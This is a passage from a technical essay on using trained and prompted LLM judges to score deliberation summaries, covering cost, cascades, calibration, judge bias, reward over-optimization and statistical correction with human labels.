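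This calculation overstates the extra cost of training a judge, because a prompted judge also needs human labels to check whether its scores match people's. If an evaluator would collect the 900 test annotations in either case, only the other 3,600 add to that cost. That lowers F to $7,200 and the break-even point against GPT-6 to about 590,000 scores. DeliberationBank would then save about $1,300 by training its own judge.

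A small judge may save less on new topics. DeliberationJudge's weak results on cellphones and flexible working suggest that each new question may need its own labels, and the 450 annotations for one question cost $900 at $2 each. An evaluator could also cut the GPT-6 bill to about $850 by scoring each summary against a random tenth of the opinions. This would still give a fair estimate of each summarizer's average, but it would no longer show whose opinions each summary had missed.

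Price alone is therefore a modest reason to train a judge instead of using one of the most expensive models, and no reason to train one instead of using one of the cheapest. Training a judge to replace a model like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite makes sense only if the judge agrees better with people.

### What prompt caching does to the bill

Prompt caching has also made prompted judges cheaper to run. When several prompts begin with the same text, the provider can process that text once, store the result and charge less for reusing it. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, published in October 2026, puts the discount on cached input at 50 to 90%. Output tokens are not discounted, and typically cost 4 to 6 times as much as uncached input tokens.

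The order of the prompt determines how much of it the provider can reuse. Microsoft's evaluation prompts used to put the text under review before the grading criteria and examples. Because that text was different every time, only the first few hundred tokens matched earlier prompts, and the provider had to reprocess everything after them. When the engineers moved the fixed material to the top, the cached share of prompt tokens for judging AI agents rose from under 1% to about 70%. In a small test on 38 items, reordering the prompt changed no scores.

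DeliberationBank would suit prompt caching, since up to 300 prompts share the same instructions, question and summary and differ only in the opinion. The opinion should therefore come last in the prompt. The shared part also has to be long enough, which on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service means at least 1,024 tokens.

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, the reply has 50, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. If an input token costs one unit, the call costs 2,000 + 250 = 2,250 units. Caching 70% of the prompt at a 90% discount saves 1,260 units, or 56% of the bill. At a 50% discount, it saves 31%. If the judge also writes a 300-token explanation, the 90% discount saves only 34%, because output makes up much more of the cost.

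Savings of 31% and 56% on GPT-6's fee would raise the break-even point from 740,000 scores to about 1.1 million and 1.7 million. The real increase could be smaller, since Li and colleagues' fees already include any caching discounts that GPT-6 received.

Microsoft also reports that grading on five or six criteria in one call, instead of separate calls, cuts input tokens by 61 to 71%. In their published prompt, Zhu and colleagues already request all four scores together, so DeliberationBank can't save any more tokens this way.

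### How a cascade works

JEV shows how a cascade can save money without losing accuracy. It is a cheap, general-purpose commercial judge whose training data are not public, whereas DeliberationJudge learned from its benchmark's own labels. Given a text, instructions and a list of allowed answers, JEV returns a probability for each answer. Li and colleagues treat the largest probability as JEV's confidence.

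Their cascade chooses the better of two responses. JEV judges each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever response comes first, and the cascade averages the results:

p(A) = ½ × [p(A when A is first) + 1 − p(B when B is first)]

Suppose JEV gives A a probability of 0.97 when A comes first, and gives B a probability of 0.15 when B comes first, which leaves 0.85 for A. The average for A is ½ × (0.97 + 0.85) = 0.91. If the threshold is 0.9, the cascade accepts A. If the average were 0.80, the cascade would send the pair to GPT-6, which would judge it without seeing JEV's answer.

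Li and colleagues chose the threshold using 96 labelled pairs. They took the lowest one that kept the cascade's accuracy within two points of GPT-6's, which was 0.9, and fixed it before testing on 1,610 other pairs. The results were:

| Test pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
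| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41.4% |

The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.7 points. It can be more accurate because the two judges make different mistakes. The pairs escalated to GPT-6 contained 85% of JEV's errors, and on the pairs that weren't escalated, JEV was sometimes right where GPT-6 was wrong. The cascade cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, although it sent only 31% of pairs to GPT-6, so these difficult pairs must also have been more expensive to judge.

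The cascade saves less when the cheap judge is weaker. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, JEV's confidence was low on most pairs, and the cascade saved only a third of the fee. In a later live test on 570 pairs from two new sets of tasks, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

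The live test used a stricter way of choosing the threshold. For each labelled pair, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts a threshold only if

average of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

The subtraction allows for chance error in a small sample. On 100 labelled pairs from one set of tasks, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the lower bound was −4.3 points, so the rule raised the threshold to 0.95. In simulations with about 100 labels, thresholds chosen without the subtraction lost more than two points on new pairs nearly half the time, compared with about 5% of the time for thresholds chosen with it.

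A cascade reduces typical waiting times more than the longest ones. When Li and colleagues ran the original cascade live on 510 pairs, the median time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. But the slowest 5% of pairs took at least 4.26 seconds, compared with 4.49 for GPT-6 alone, because an escalated pair goes through both judges.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

Li and colleagues compared their cascade with GPT-6, whose verdicts can differ from people's. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead sets the threshold by agreement with people. An evaluator chooses a target, such as 90%, and the method guarantees that the verdicts it gives will match the human majority at least that often. The guarantee can fail because it depends on a random sample of labels, but the evaluator also sets the chance of failure, for instance at 10%.

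The method starts with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds 10%. If a threshold accepts 200 verdicts and 10 disagree with the labels, the observed rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is only 7.5%, but the upper limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails.

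Jung and colleagues tested this on TL;DR's comparisons of Reddit summaries, using 500 human labels to set the confidence thresholds. Each comparison started with Mistral-7B and moved to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, when the previous model's confidence was too low. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. It met its 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as guaranteed. It reached a verdict on only 55.7% of the comparisons, and the two cheaper models supplied just over half of those verdicts.

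A benchmark can't ignore the other 44.3%. On a set of chatbot answers, people also agreed less on the cases without a verdict, so leaving them out would change what the benchmark measures. The evaluator would have to pay people to judge them or report that the summarizers are too close to tell apart.

The guarantee would also be harder to meet on DeliberationBank, which has only one label per instance and therefore no majority to match. If DeliberationBank's annotators agree about as often as TL;DR's labelers did (72%), only the easiest cases would meet a 90% target for matching single labels.

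Getting good confidence estimates can also use up the savings. Jung and colleagues found that models overestimated how often people would agree with them, so they prompted each model five times, with different example judgements each time, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 on TL;DR, this cut the average gap between confidence and agreement from 0.196 to 0.039. But on the chatbot data, the cascade with five prompts cost 2.8 times as much as prompting GPT-4 once for every pair. With one prompt, the cascade cost only 0.66 times as much as GPT-4 and judged nearly as many pairs (60.9%, compared with 63.2% with five prompts).

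### When does escalation fail?

A cascade needs a confidence signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. JEV's confidence scored 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.73 on JudgeBench, but 0.498 on the general responses that it had to judge without a source text. No threshold can help there, because JEV was just as confident when it was wrong. (Misleading style also weakens the signal, though less severely.)

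This is a concern for DeliberationBank, where the judge receives one person's opinion but not the others behind the summary. The judge's confidence may therefore be more useful for representativeness, which depends on that one opinion, than for informativeness.

Escalation also can't correct an error that both judges make. GPT-6 shared 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared JEV with three low-priced prompted judges. Li and colleagues report that the prompted judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A cascade starting with JEV saved money in that study but barely beat the best single judge.

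It is sometimes better to ask a small model several times than to call a larger one. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had models score four answers to each question and counted a judgement as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time with one score per answer. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost. A scheme that used the smaller model's uncertainty to decide how often to call GPT-5.4 reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the cost.

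One study measured uncertainty by how much the small model's scores varied between runs, which gave an AUROC of only about 0.60. That is a much weaker signal than JEV's confidence on RewardBench, which may explain why escalation worked with JEV but not in this study. Ties, which counted as errors, also exaggerate the benefit of averaging. GPT-5.4 tied in 20.4% of cases with single whole-number scores, but in only 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. A judge that outputs decimals has few ties to break, so it would gain less from averaging.

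A cascade that produces scores, as DeliberationBank would need, can also distort comparisons between summarizers if its two judges score on different scales. A cascade that chooses between two answers avoids this problem. Suppose the larger model scores summaries 0.1 lower than the small judge does for the same quality. If the cascade escalates 40% of one summarizer's cases and 20% of another's, the first summarizer's average drops 0.02 more than the second's, even if their summaries are equally good. DeliberationJudge's scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 differ by only 0.003, so a shift of that size could reverse their order. The evaluator would have to put both judges on the same scale before mixing their scores.

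### Adding a confidence estimate to a regression judge

DeliberationJudge can't be the first stage of a cascade in its present form because it outputs four scores and no confidence estimate. A score of 0.75 means that a summary is good, but it doesn't show how likely that score is to be right. Several methods can add an estimate of uncertainty.

The simplest way to estimate the judge's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of, say, five copies with different random seeds. The average of their scores becomes the final score, and the spread between them measures the uncertainty. Five copies would take about 29 hours to score the whole benchmark and cost about $87 at $3 an hour, still far less than GPT-6. A cheaper option is to train one judge and leave dropout on during scoring, so that repeated runs give slightly different scores.

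Another option is to have the judge predict its own error. For each dimension, the regression head outputs a score m and a variance v, and training minimizes

loss = (y − m)² / 2v + ½ log v

where y is the human label. The first term penalizes large errors less when the judge has predicted a high variance, while the second stops it from predicting a high variance everywhere. If the error is 0.25, the loss is 0.82 when the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 and −0.89 when it is 0.25, so admitting uncertainty pays off. If the error is only 0.05, the losses are −2.18 and −1.37, and the more confident prediction does better.

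The ordinal regression head described earlier would also work, since it gives a probability for each possible rating. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that such training encourages probabilities that match the real frequencies, whereas general-purpose language models report their uncertainty unreliably. A judge trained for 30 epochs on only 3,600 examples could still become overconfident, so researchers should check its probabilities against held-out labels.

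Uncertainty is a good reason to pass a case to a larger model only when it comes from what the judge failed to learn, often because the case is unlike its training data. The spread of an ensemble mainly captures this kind of uncertainty, while predicted variance mostly captures disagreement among people, which a larger model can't remove.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a cascade on this principle. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human comparisons and added a layer that estimates how far each new pair lies from the training data. This needs only one pass through one model, and it lowered accuracy on RewardBench by just 0.4 points. The cascade then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model:

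| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Total time, most uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Sending 42.5% of pairs to the larger model gave 86% of the possible improvement in 55% of the time. Xu and colleagues used a judge that compares two answers directly because the spread of scores can be misleading when a judge learns separate scores from comparisons. Two copies of such a judge can give every answer different scores and still rank the answers identically. They note that regression on ratings doesn't have this problem, so an ensemble of DeliberationJudges should give a more meaningful spread.

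Escalation helps only if the larger model is better on the cases it receives. On DeliberationBank's original topics, DeliberationJudge agreed with the annotators better than any prompted model Zhu and colleagues tested, so passing its uncertain cases to one of those models could make the scores worse. A cascade is more promising on new topics, where DeliberationJudge is weak. There, an estimate of distance from the training data should send most cases to the larger model, and the evaluator would pay nearly that model's full price until there were enough new labels to retrain the small one.

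## What goes wrong in a ranking built from the judge's scores?

A small judge model can score every summary many times, which makes a ranking of summarizers look very precise. Averaging the scores removes the judge's random errors, but if the judge consistently scores one summarizer's writing too high, that error remains however many scores are averaged.

### Why more scores don't remove bias

The expected squared error of a summarizer's average score is

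mean squared error = bias² + variance / N

where the bias is the judge's consistent error for that summarizer, the variance measures how much its individual scores differ, and N is the number of independent scores. Suppose the bias is 0.01 and the standard error, which is the square root of variance / N, is 0.002. The typical error is then √(0.0001 + 0.000004), or 0.0102. Collecting 100 times as many scores would reduce it only to 0.0100.

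The DeliberationBank leaderboard has gaps of about this size. The table shows the top six of its 18 summarizers and the last one, with the judge's scores converted to the five-point rating scale (score × 8 − 1):

| Rank | Summarizer | Judge's score | Approximate rating | Graded by people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5-mini | 0.622 ± 0.004 | 3.98 | No |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 0.617 ± 0.005 | 3.94 | Yes |
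| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.615 ± 0.004 | 3.92 | No |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4 | 0.614 ± 0.004 | 3.91 | Yes |
| 5 | Qwen3-32B | 0.609 ± 0.006 | 3.87 | Yes |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.605 ± 0.004 | 3.84 | No |
| 18 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 ± 0.004 | 3.40 | No |

The intervals show how much the averages might change with another sample of summaries and opinions scored by the same judge. They don't include the judge's own error.

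A bias of 0.01, or 0.08 points on the rating scale, would be enough to reorder the top places. If the judge overrates GPT-5-mini by that much, its correct score is 0.612 and it belongs in fourth place. If the judge also underrates Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.01, Flash should be ahead of GPT-5-mini. Opposite biases of this size could reverse the order of any two of the top six models.

Lower in the ranking, Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.583, ahead of Qwen3-30B (0.571) and both versions of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.580 and 0.576). Zhu and colleagues suggest that architecture and training stability explain the irregularities among the Qwen models. A small bias in the judge towards Qwen3-1.7B's style would explain them equally well. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, confirming the gap between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B would take about 900 human ratings of each model.

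### A measured example from translation

Machine translation provides direct evidence of such biases, because people have rated the output of many translation systems. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examined XCOMET, a trained judge of translations. XCOMET's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of single passages, higher than DeliberationJudge's correlation with its annotators.

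The researchers fitted one curve that converts XCOMET's scores to the human scale, using all 15 systems that translated from Chinese to English. If XCOMET treated every system alike, the converted averages would match the human ones. For several systems they did not (scores closer to zero are better):

| Translation system | Human average | Human rank | Converted XCOMET average | XCOMET rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
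| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | 1 | −2.92 | 2 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.43 | 12 | −4.91 | 15 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | 15 | −4.58 | 12 |

XCOMET overrated NLLB-Greedy by 2.00 points and underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.82. The difference between these errors, 2.82 points, is 63% of the range of human averages. NLLB-Greedy, the worst system, therefore moved up three places, even though XCOMET's scores for single passages agreed fairly well with human scores.

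DeliberationJudge's biases could be smaller or larger. Measuring them requires human ratings for each summarizer, and 13 of the 18 have none.

### Are the gaps between summarizers too narrow?

XCOMET's converted averages also cover a narrower range than the human ones, 2.1 points instead of 4.5. Predictions from imperfect information usually have this problem, because training with squared error pulls them towards the average. For a well-fitted judge, the standard deviation of the scores equals that of the human labels multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.45, the scores are less than half as spread out as the labels.

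A narrower range of scores for individual summaries doesn't necessarily mean smaller gaps between summarizers. Suppose summaries that cover most viewpoints deserve 0.70 and the rest deserve 0.50. Summarizer A covers most viewpoints 80% of the time and summarizer B 40% of the time, so their correct averages are 0.66 and 0.58. If the human ratings are noisy but the judge has learned to recognize good coverage, the judge gives scores of 0.70 and 0.50. The noise averages out, and the gap between the summarizers remains 0.08.

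Now suppose the judge recognizes the level of coverage correctly only 75% of the time. A summary that appears to have good coverage actually has it 82% of the time, so the best prediction is 0.66, compared with 0.57 for a summary that appears to have poor coverage. The averages become 0.63 for A and 0.61 for B, and the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the small differences on their leaderboard that most of the models summarize about equally well. They may be right, but a judge that misses much of what separates good summaries from bad ones would also produce small differences. Comparing the average human and judge scores for the five summarizers that people graded would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers publish rank correlations for these five, but those compare only the order of the summarizers, so they can't show whether the judge's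 scores are closer together than the human ones.

The judge may have learned the typical ratings of the five summarizers in its training data, and may pull the scores of unfamiliar ones towards the average. An exceptionally good new summarizer would then score too low. If the judge instead narrowed every gap between summarizers by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same.

### Are minority opinions under-represented?

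Zhu and colleagues' most important finding about the summarizers is that they represent unusual opinions less well than common ones. The researchers defined a minority opinion in two ways. In one, they took the questions on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, collected 1,000 new opinions on each, and counted writers as the minority if they said their view differed from that of most Americans.

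The second method ignored what people said about themselves. A small language model turned each opinion into a vector, and the researchers grouped the vectors by stance or topic. Within each group, they measured how isolated each opinion was compared with its 20 nearest neighbours, and labelled the most isolated tenth as the minority. One such opinion was that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race.

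DeliberationJudge then scored how well summaries represented each opinion. Scores were lower for people who considered themselves in the minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the isolated opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers applied the second method to all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036, or about 0.29 points on the rating scale.

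Zhu and colleagues checked whether unequal group sizes could explain this by choosing random groups of the same size as the minority. These groups showed an average gap of only 0.001. Fewer than 10% of the opinions selected by either definition were selected by both, yet both definitions produced a gap in the same direction. The researchers argue that summarizers concentrate on dominant patterns and so pass over views that are rare or that people express with little confidence.

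However, the judge may give lower scores to unusual opinions, whatever the summary contains. Its training data included few such opinions, and it may fail to match an oddly worded view to a general sentence in the summary that covers it. The random groups can't rule this out, because their opinions are as typical as everyone else's. Using two definitions of a minority doesn't rule it out either, since the same judge scored both.

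The gap is also surprisingly uniform. It varies only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 summarizers, which range from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to the frontier models of 2025. A fault in the judge would tend to produce a similar gap for every summarizer, but so would the task itself, because any short summary of 300 opinions has to leave out rare details. The uniformity is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

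The problem could even be worse than the judge's scores indicate. If the judge predicts near-average scores for unfamiliar opinions, its scores will be too high for some people whom the summary represents badly.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could show each summary to people whose opinions went into it and ask how well it represents them. About 200 people with unusual opinions and 200 others would usually be enough to detect a gap of 0.29 points. A gap of about that size in their ratings would mean that the summaries do represent the minority less well. If the two groups give equal ratings but the judge's scores still differ, the gap is an error in the judge's scores.

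People with unusual opinions might also rate every summary harshly. To check this, the researchers could show them a second version that adds a sentence about their view. If their ratings clearly rose, that would show that leaving out their view mattered to them.

DeliberationBank's existing labels would allow a cheaper first test. Each of its 4,500 annotators wrote an opinion before rating a summary, so the researchers could identify the tenth with the most isolated opinions and compare their ratings of representativeness with everyone else's. The difference would have a standard error of about 0.05 points, small enough to detect a gap of 0.29. But the summaries did not include these annotators' opinions, so the test would measure how well the summaries represent people with similar views, not the people who contributed opinions to them.

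### Length, style and layout

A judge can also learn to reward features that often accompany quality but don't guarantee it. Li and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts from RM-Bench, which presents the same good and bad answers in three writing styles. JEV picked the better answer 85.4% of the time when both were in the same style, but only 76.6% when the worse one was more elaborate. On those harder pairs, the reward model Skywork scored 70.6%, while GPT-6 scored 90.1%, down from 91.8% on same-style pairs.

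Elaborate writing also raised JEV's accuracy when the better answer was the more elaborate one. On chat questions, JEV was then 10.1 points more accurate than GPT-6, but it was 9.1 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. A test in which good answers are usually more elaborate would hide this weakness.

Length alone doesn't explain JEV's errors. On JudgeBench pairs with answers of different lengths, JEV chose the longer answer 46% of the time, while the longer one was correct 50% of the time.

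The best evidence on summaries concerns length. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred them (84.1%). But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model's scores depended on more than length, since it also gave lower scores to 97.2% of summaries after the researchers swapped the roles of the people involved.

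People may like longer summaries too, often for good reasons. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred their trained summarizer's outputs to human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. An evaluator should therefore remove only the part of the judge's preference for length that people don't share.

The published prompt in DeliberationBank sets no length limit, so some summarizers may write longer summaries than others. If the judge added 0.01 more than readers would for every extra 100 words, a summarizer that writes 100 words more than its rivals could rank several places higher as a result. Publishing average lengths and asking each summarizer for summaries of a fixed length would show how much length affects the ranking.

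Another of the benchmark's results should also be checked for the effect of length. Average scores rise as the number of opinions grows from 10 to about 100, then level off. One would expect a summary to represent each person better when it has only ten opinions to cover. Summaries of larger sets may contain more varied information, which the informativeness score should reward, but they may also just be longer.

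Layout could matter as well, though the evidence is weaker. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four prompted judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by changing only blank lines, spaces or indentation in texts they had to grade. In the table, the figures are the average share of judgements that matched the expected one:

| Texts | Three layout changes | Paraphrase | Same text repeated |
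|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, graded 1 to 6 | 35.0–52.5% | 60.0% | 37.5% |
| Possibly harmful responses (HarmBench) | 50.0–61.7% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| Responses to security-related requests (FORTRESS) | 72.5–82.5% | 57.5% | 83.3% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes usually disrupt these judges more than paraphrasing does. But most tests used only about ten texts, and the essay judgements were just as unreliable when nothing changed, so much of the apparent effect on essays may be random variation between runs.

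DeliberationJudge has no such variation, which makes the effect of layout easy to test. Researchers could turn paragraphs into bullet points, add headings or remove blank lines, and measure the change in score. They would need no new human labels as long as the words stay the same.

### What happens when summarizers are tuned to the judge?

The summarizers discussed so far were not tuned to the judge's scores. When developers use those scores to train a summarizer or to choose among its outputs, its summaries shift towards whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

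Stiennon and colleagues showed this in 2020 by optimizing summarizers to different degrees against an earlier version of their reward model. With light optimization, people preferred the new summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further improvement while human preference fell, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in more detail. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller judges on labels from this model, then used the judges to improve another model's answers.

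One method they tried is called best-of-n. The model writes n answers, and the judge picks the one with the highest score. True quality followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here R is the gain in true quality over an unselected answer, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the judge. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the gain reverses sooner. R peaks when d is α/(2β).

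With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in true quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

For quality to fall, the judge must make systematic errors, such as overrating unusual texts unlike those it was trained on. Random error can't explain the fall. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores always raises expected quality, though by less than the scores rise. When quality and noise have equal variance, half the apparent gain is real.

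Gao and colleagues found that larger judges and more training labels led to higher true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. DeliberationJudge had 3,600 training examples, but this threshold may not apply to it, because Gao and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models on comparisons of answers to a wide range of instructions.

Penalizing length doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate judge. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models also exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones did.

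### Does a second judge solve the problem?

Evaluators often respond by using one judge for tuning and another for testing. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found that this can fail when the judges are related. In one experiment, they generated 20 translations of each English text into Chinese and used a metric to select one. COMET and BLEURT are trained judges, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference:

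| Used for selection | COMET score | BLEURT score | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

For three of the four language pairs, selection improved the scores from both trained judges. For English to Chinese, each judge's scores clearly improved only when that same judge was used to make the selection.

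That agreement is only limited reassurance, because trained judges often learn from similar data with similar architectures and so can make the same mistakes. Even on the Chinese translations, selecting with BLEURT inflated COMET's scores for individual passages relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. COMET's scores were also too high relative to human ratings for a system that had used COMET to choose its output.

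Choosing training data with a judge has a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained three copies of a small Gemma model, each on translations that a different judge had selected. On most measures, all three beat a copy trained on random data, so filtering did help. But each copy ranked first when scored by the judge that had chosen its data.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking for a public competition may favour systems that developers had tuned to the metrics it uses. They combined trained and prompted judges to reduce the risk, but some participants had also used one of the prompted methods as a reward model.

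The results for Egyptian Arabic show how much the choice of judge can matter. Shy-hunyuan-MT, with 7 billion parameters, ranked first overall, and all three trained judges scored it above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both prompted judges scored Gemini higher, with GPT-4.1 giving it 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. Tuning Shy-hunyuan-MT to the trained judges would produce this pattern, but so could a real disagreement about quality, and Kocmi and colleagues do not say how the system was built. The organizers used professional annotators for the official ranking, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025).

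### DeliberationJudge as a reward model

Zhu and colleagues propose that developers could fine-tune DeliberationJudge as a reward model to produce summaries that represent people better. A summarizer trained with this reward model might improve, but its DeliberationBank score would no longer be good evidence of the improvement.

Using the judge to choose among even a few summaries could change the leaderboard. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash writes 16 summaries of each set of opinions, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best summary with DeliberationJudge would raise Flash's average score from 0.605 to 0.623 and move it from sixth place to first. If half the variance in scores were noise, the real improvement would be only 0.009, enough to match fourth place.

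Developers who want to use DeliberationJudge for training should therefore test their summarizers another way. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, used one judge only to select translations, reported results from five other metrics, and had people evaluate the English–Japanese translations. For deliberation summaries, a second judge should at least be trained on labels from different annotators and start from a different base model. It could still share some of DeliberationJudge's preferences, so people should rate a sample of the tuned summarizer's summaries before the summarizer enters the ranking.

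## How can human labels correct the judge's scores?

An evaluator can remove a judge's bias from a summarizer's average score without asking people to grade everything. The judge scores every item (here, an opinion paired with a summary), and people rate a random sample of the same items. The average gap between human and judge scores in the sample is an estimate of the judge's error:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled items

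Suppose a judge gives one summarizer's 38,700 items an average of 3.94 on the five-point scale. (The averages in this example are invented.) People rate a random sample of 200 of these items and give them an average of 3.70. The judge's average on the same 200 is 3.90. The gap is 3.70 − 3.90 = −0.20, so the corrected average is 3.94 − 0.20 = 3.74.

That is slightly higher than the human average of 3.70. The judge scored the sampled items 0.04 lower than the full set, which suggests that the sample included slightly worse summaries by chance, and the formula adjusts for this. The formula corrects only the average, so the judge's scores for single items remain as inaccurate as before.

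### An early test on summaries

Survey statisticians have long used estimators of this kind. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the idea to generated text, using a technique called control variates. They collected about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions, then combined them with automatic scores such as ROUGE. This reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7 to 13%, compared with a plain human average of the same precision.

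Their analysis gives two reasons for this small saving. The number of plain human labels that one label is worth, once the automatic scores are added, is

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and the average rating that many people would give, and γ measures label noise. More exactly, γ is the variance among people rating the same summary divided by the variance in quality between summaries. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00. Even a perfect automatic score, with ρ = 1, would then make each label worth only two.

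Reducing the noise can be expensive. When Chaganty and colleagues asked workers to edit each summary until it read well, and used the amount of editing as the score, γ (the noise relative to the variation in quality) fell from 1.00 to 0.36. That cuts the number of labels needed by about a third, which doesn't make up for the rise in price per summary from about $0.15 to $0.40.

### Prediction-powered inference

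Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the same idea into a general method for averages, medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For an average, the 95% confidence interval is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(Var(human − judge)/n + Var(judge)/N)

where n is the number of labelled items and N is the number that only the judge scores. The interval doesn't depend on the judge being accurate. It does require the labelled items to be a random sample from the same population as the rest, and the judge must not have learned from their labels. The formula also treats items as independent, so it is best to spread the labels over as many summaries as possible. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently checked the method and found that its intervals were valid, unlike those of an earlier correction method.

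In the invented example, suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.48, and the correlation between them is 0.48. The variance of the gap is then 1 + 0.48² − 2 × 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.77, and the corrected average is 3.74 ± 0.12. The 200 human ratings alone would give 3.70 ± 0.14. The judge's scores alone would appear to give 3.94 ± 0.005, a narrow interval around the wrong value.

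DeliberationBank doesn't quite meet the requirement for a matching sample. The judge's leaderboard scores are based on opinions that were included in the summaries, but the annotators' opinions were not included. A summary of ten opinions probably represents those ten people better than it represents an eleventh. Zhu and colleagues could collect ratings from the original contributors, or they could have the judge also score every summary against the annotators' opinions and report how well the summaries represent the wider public.

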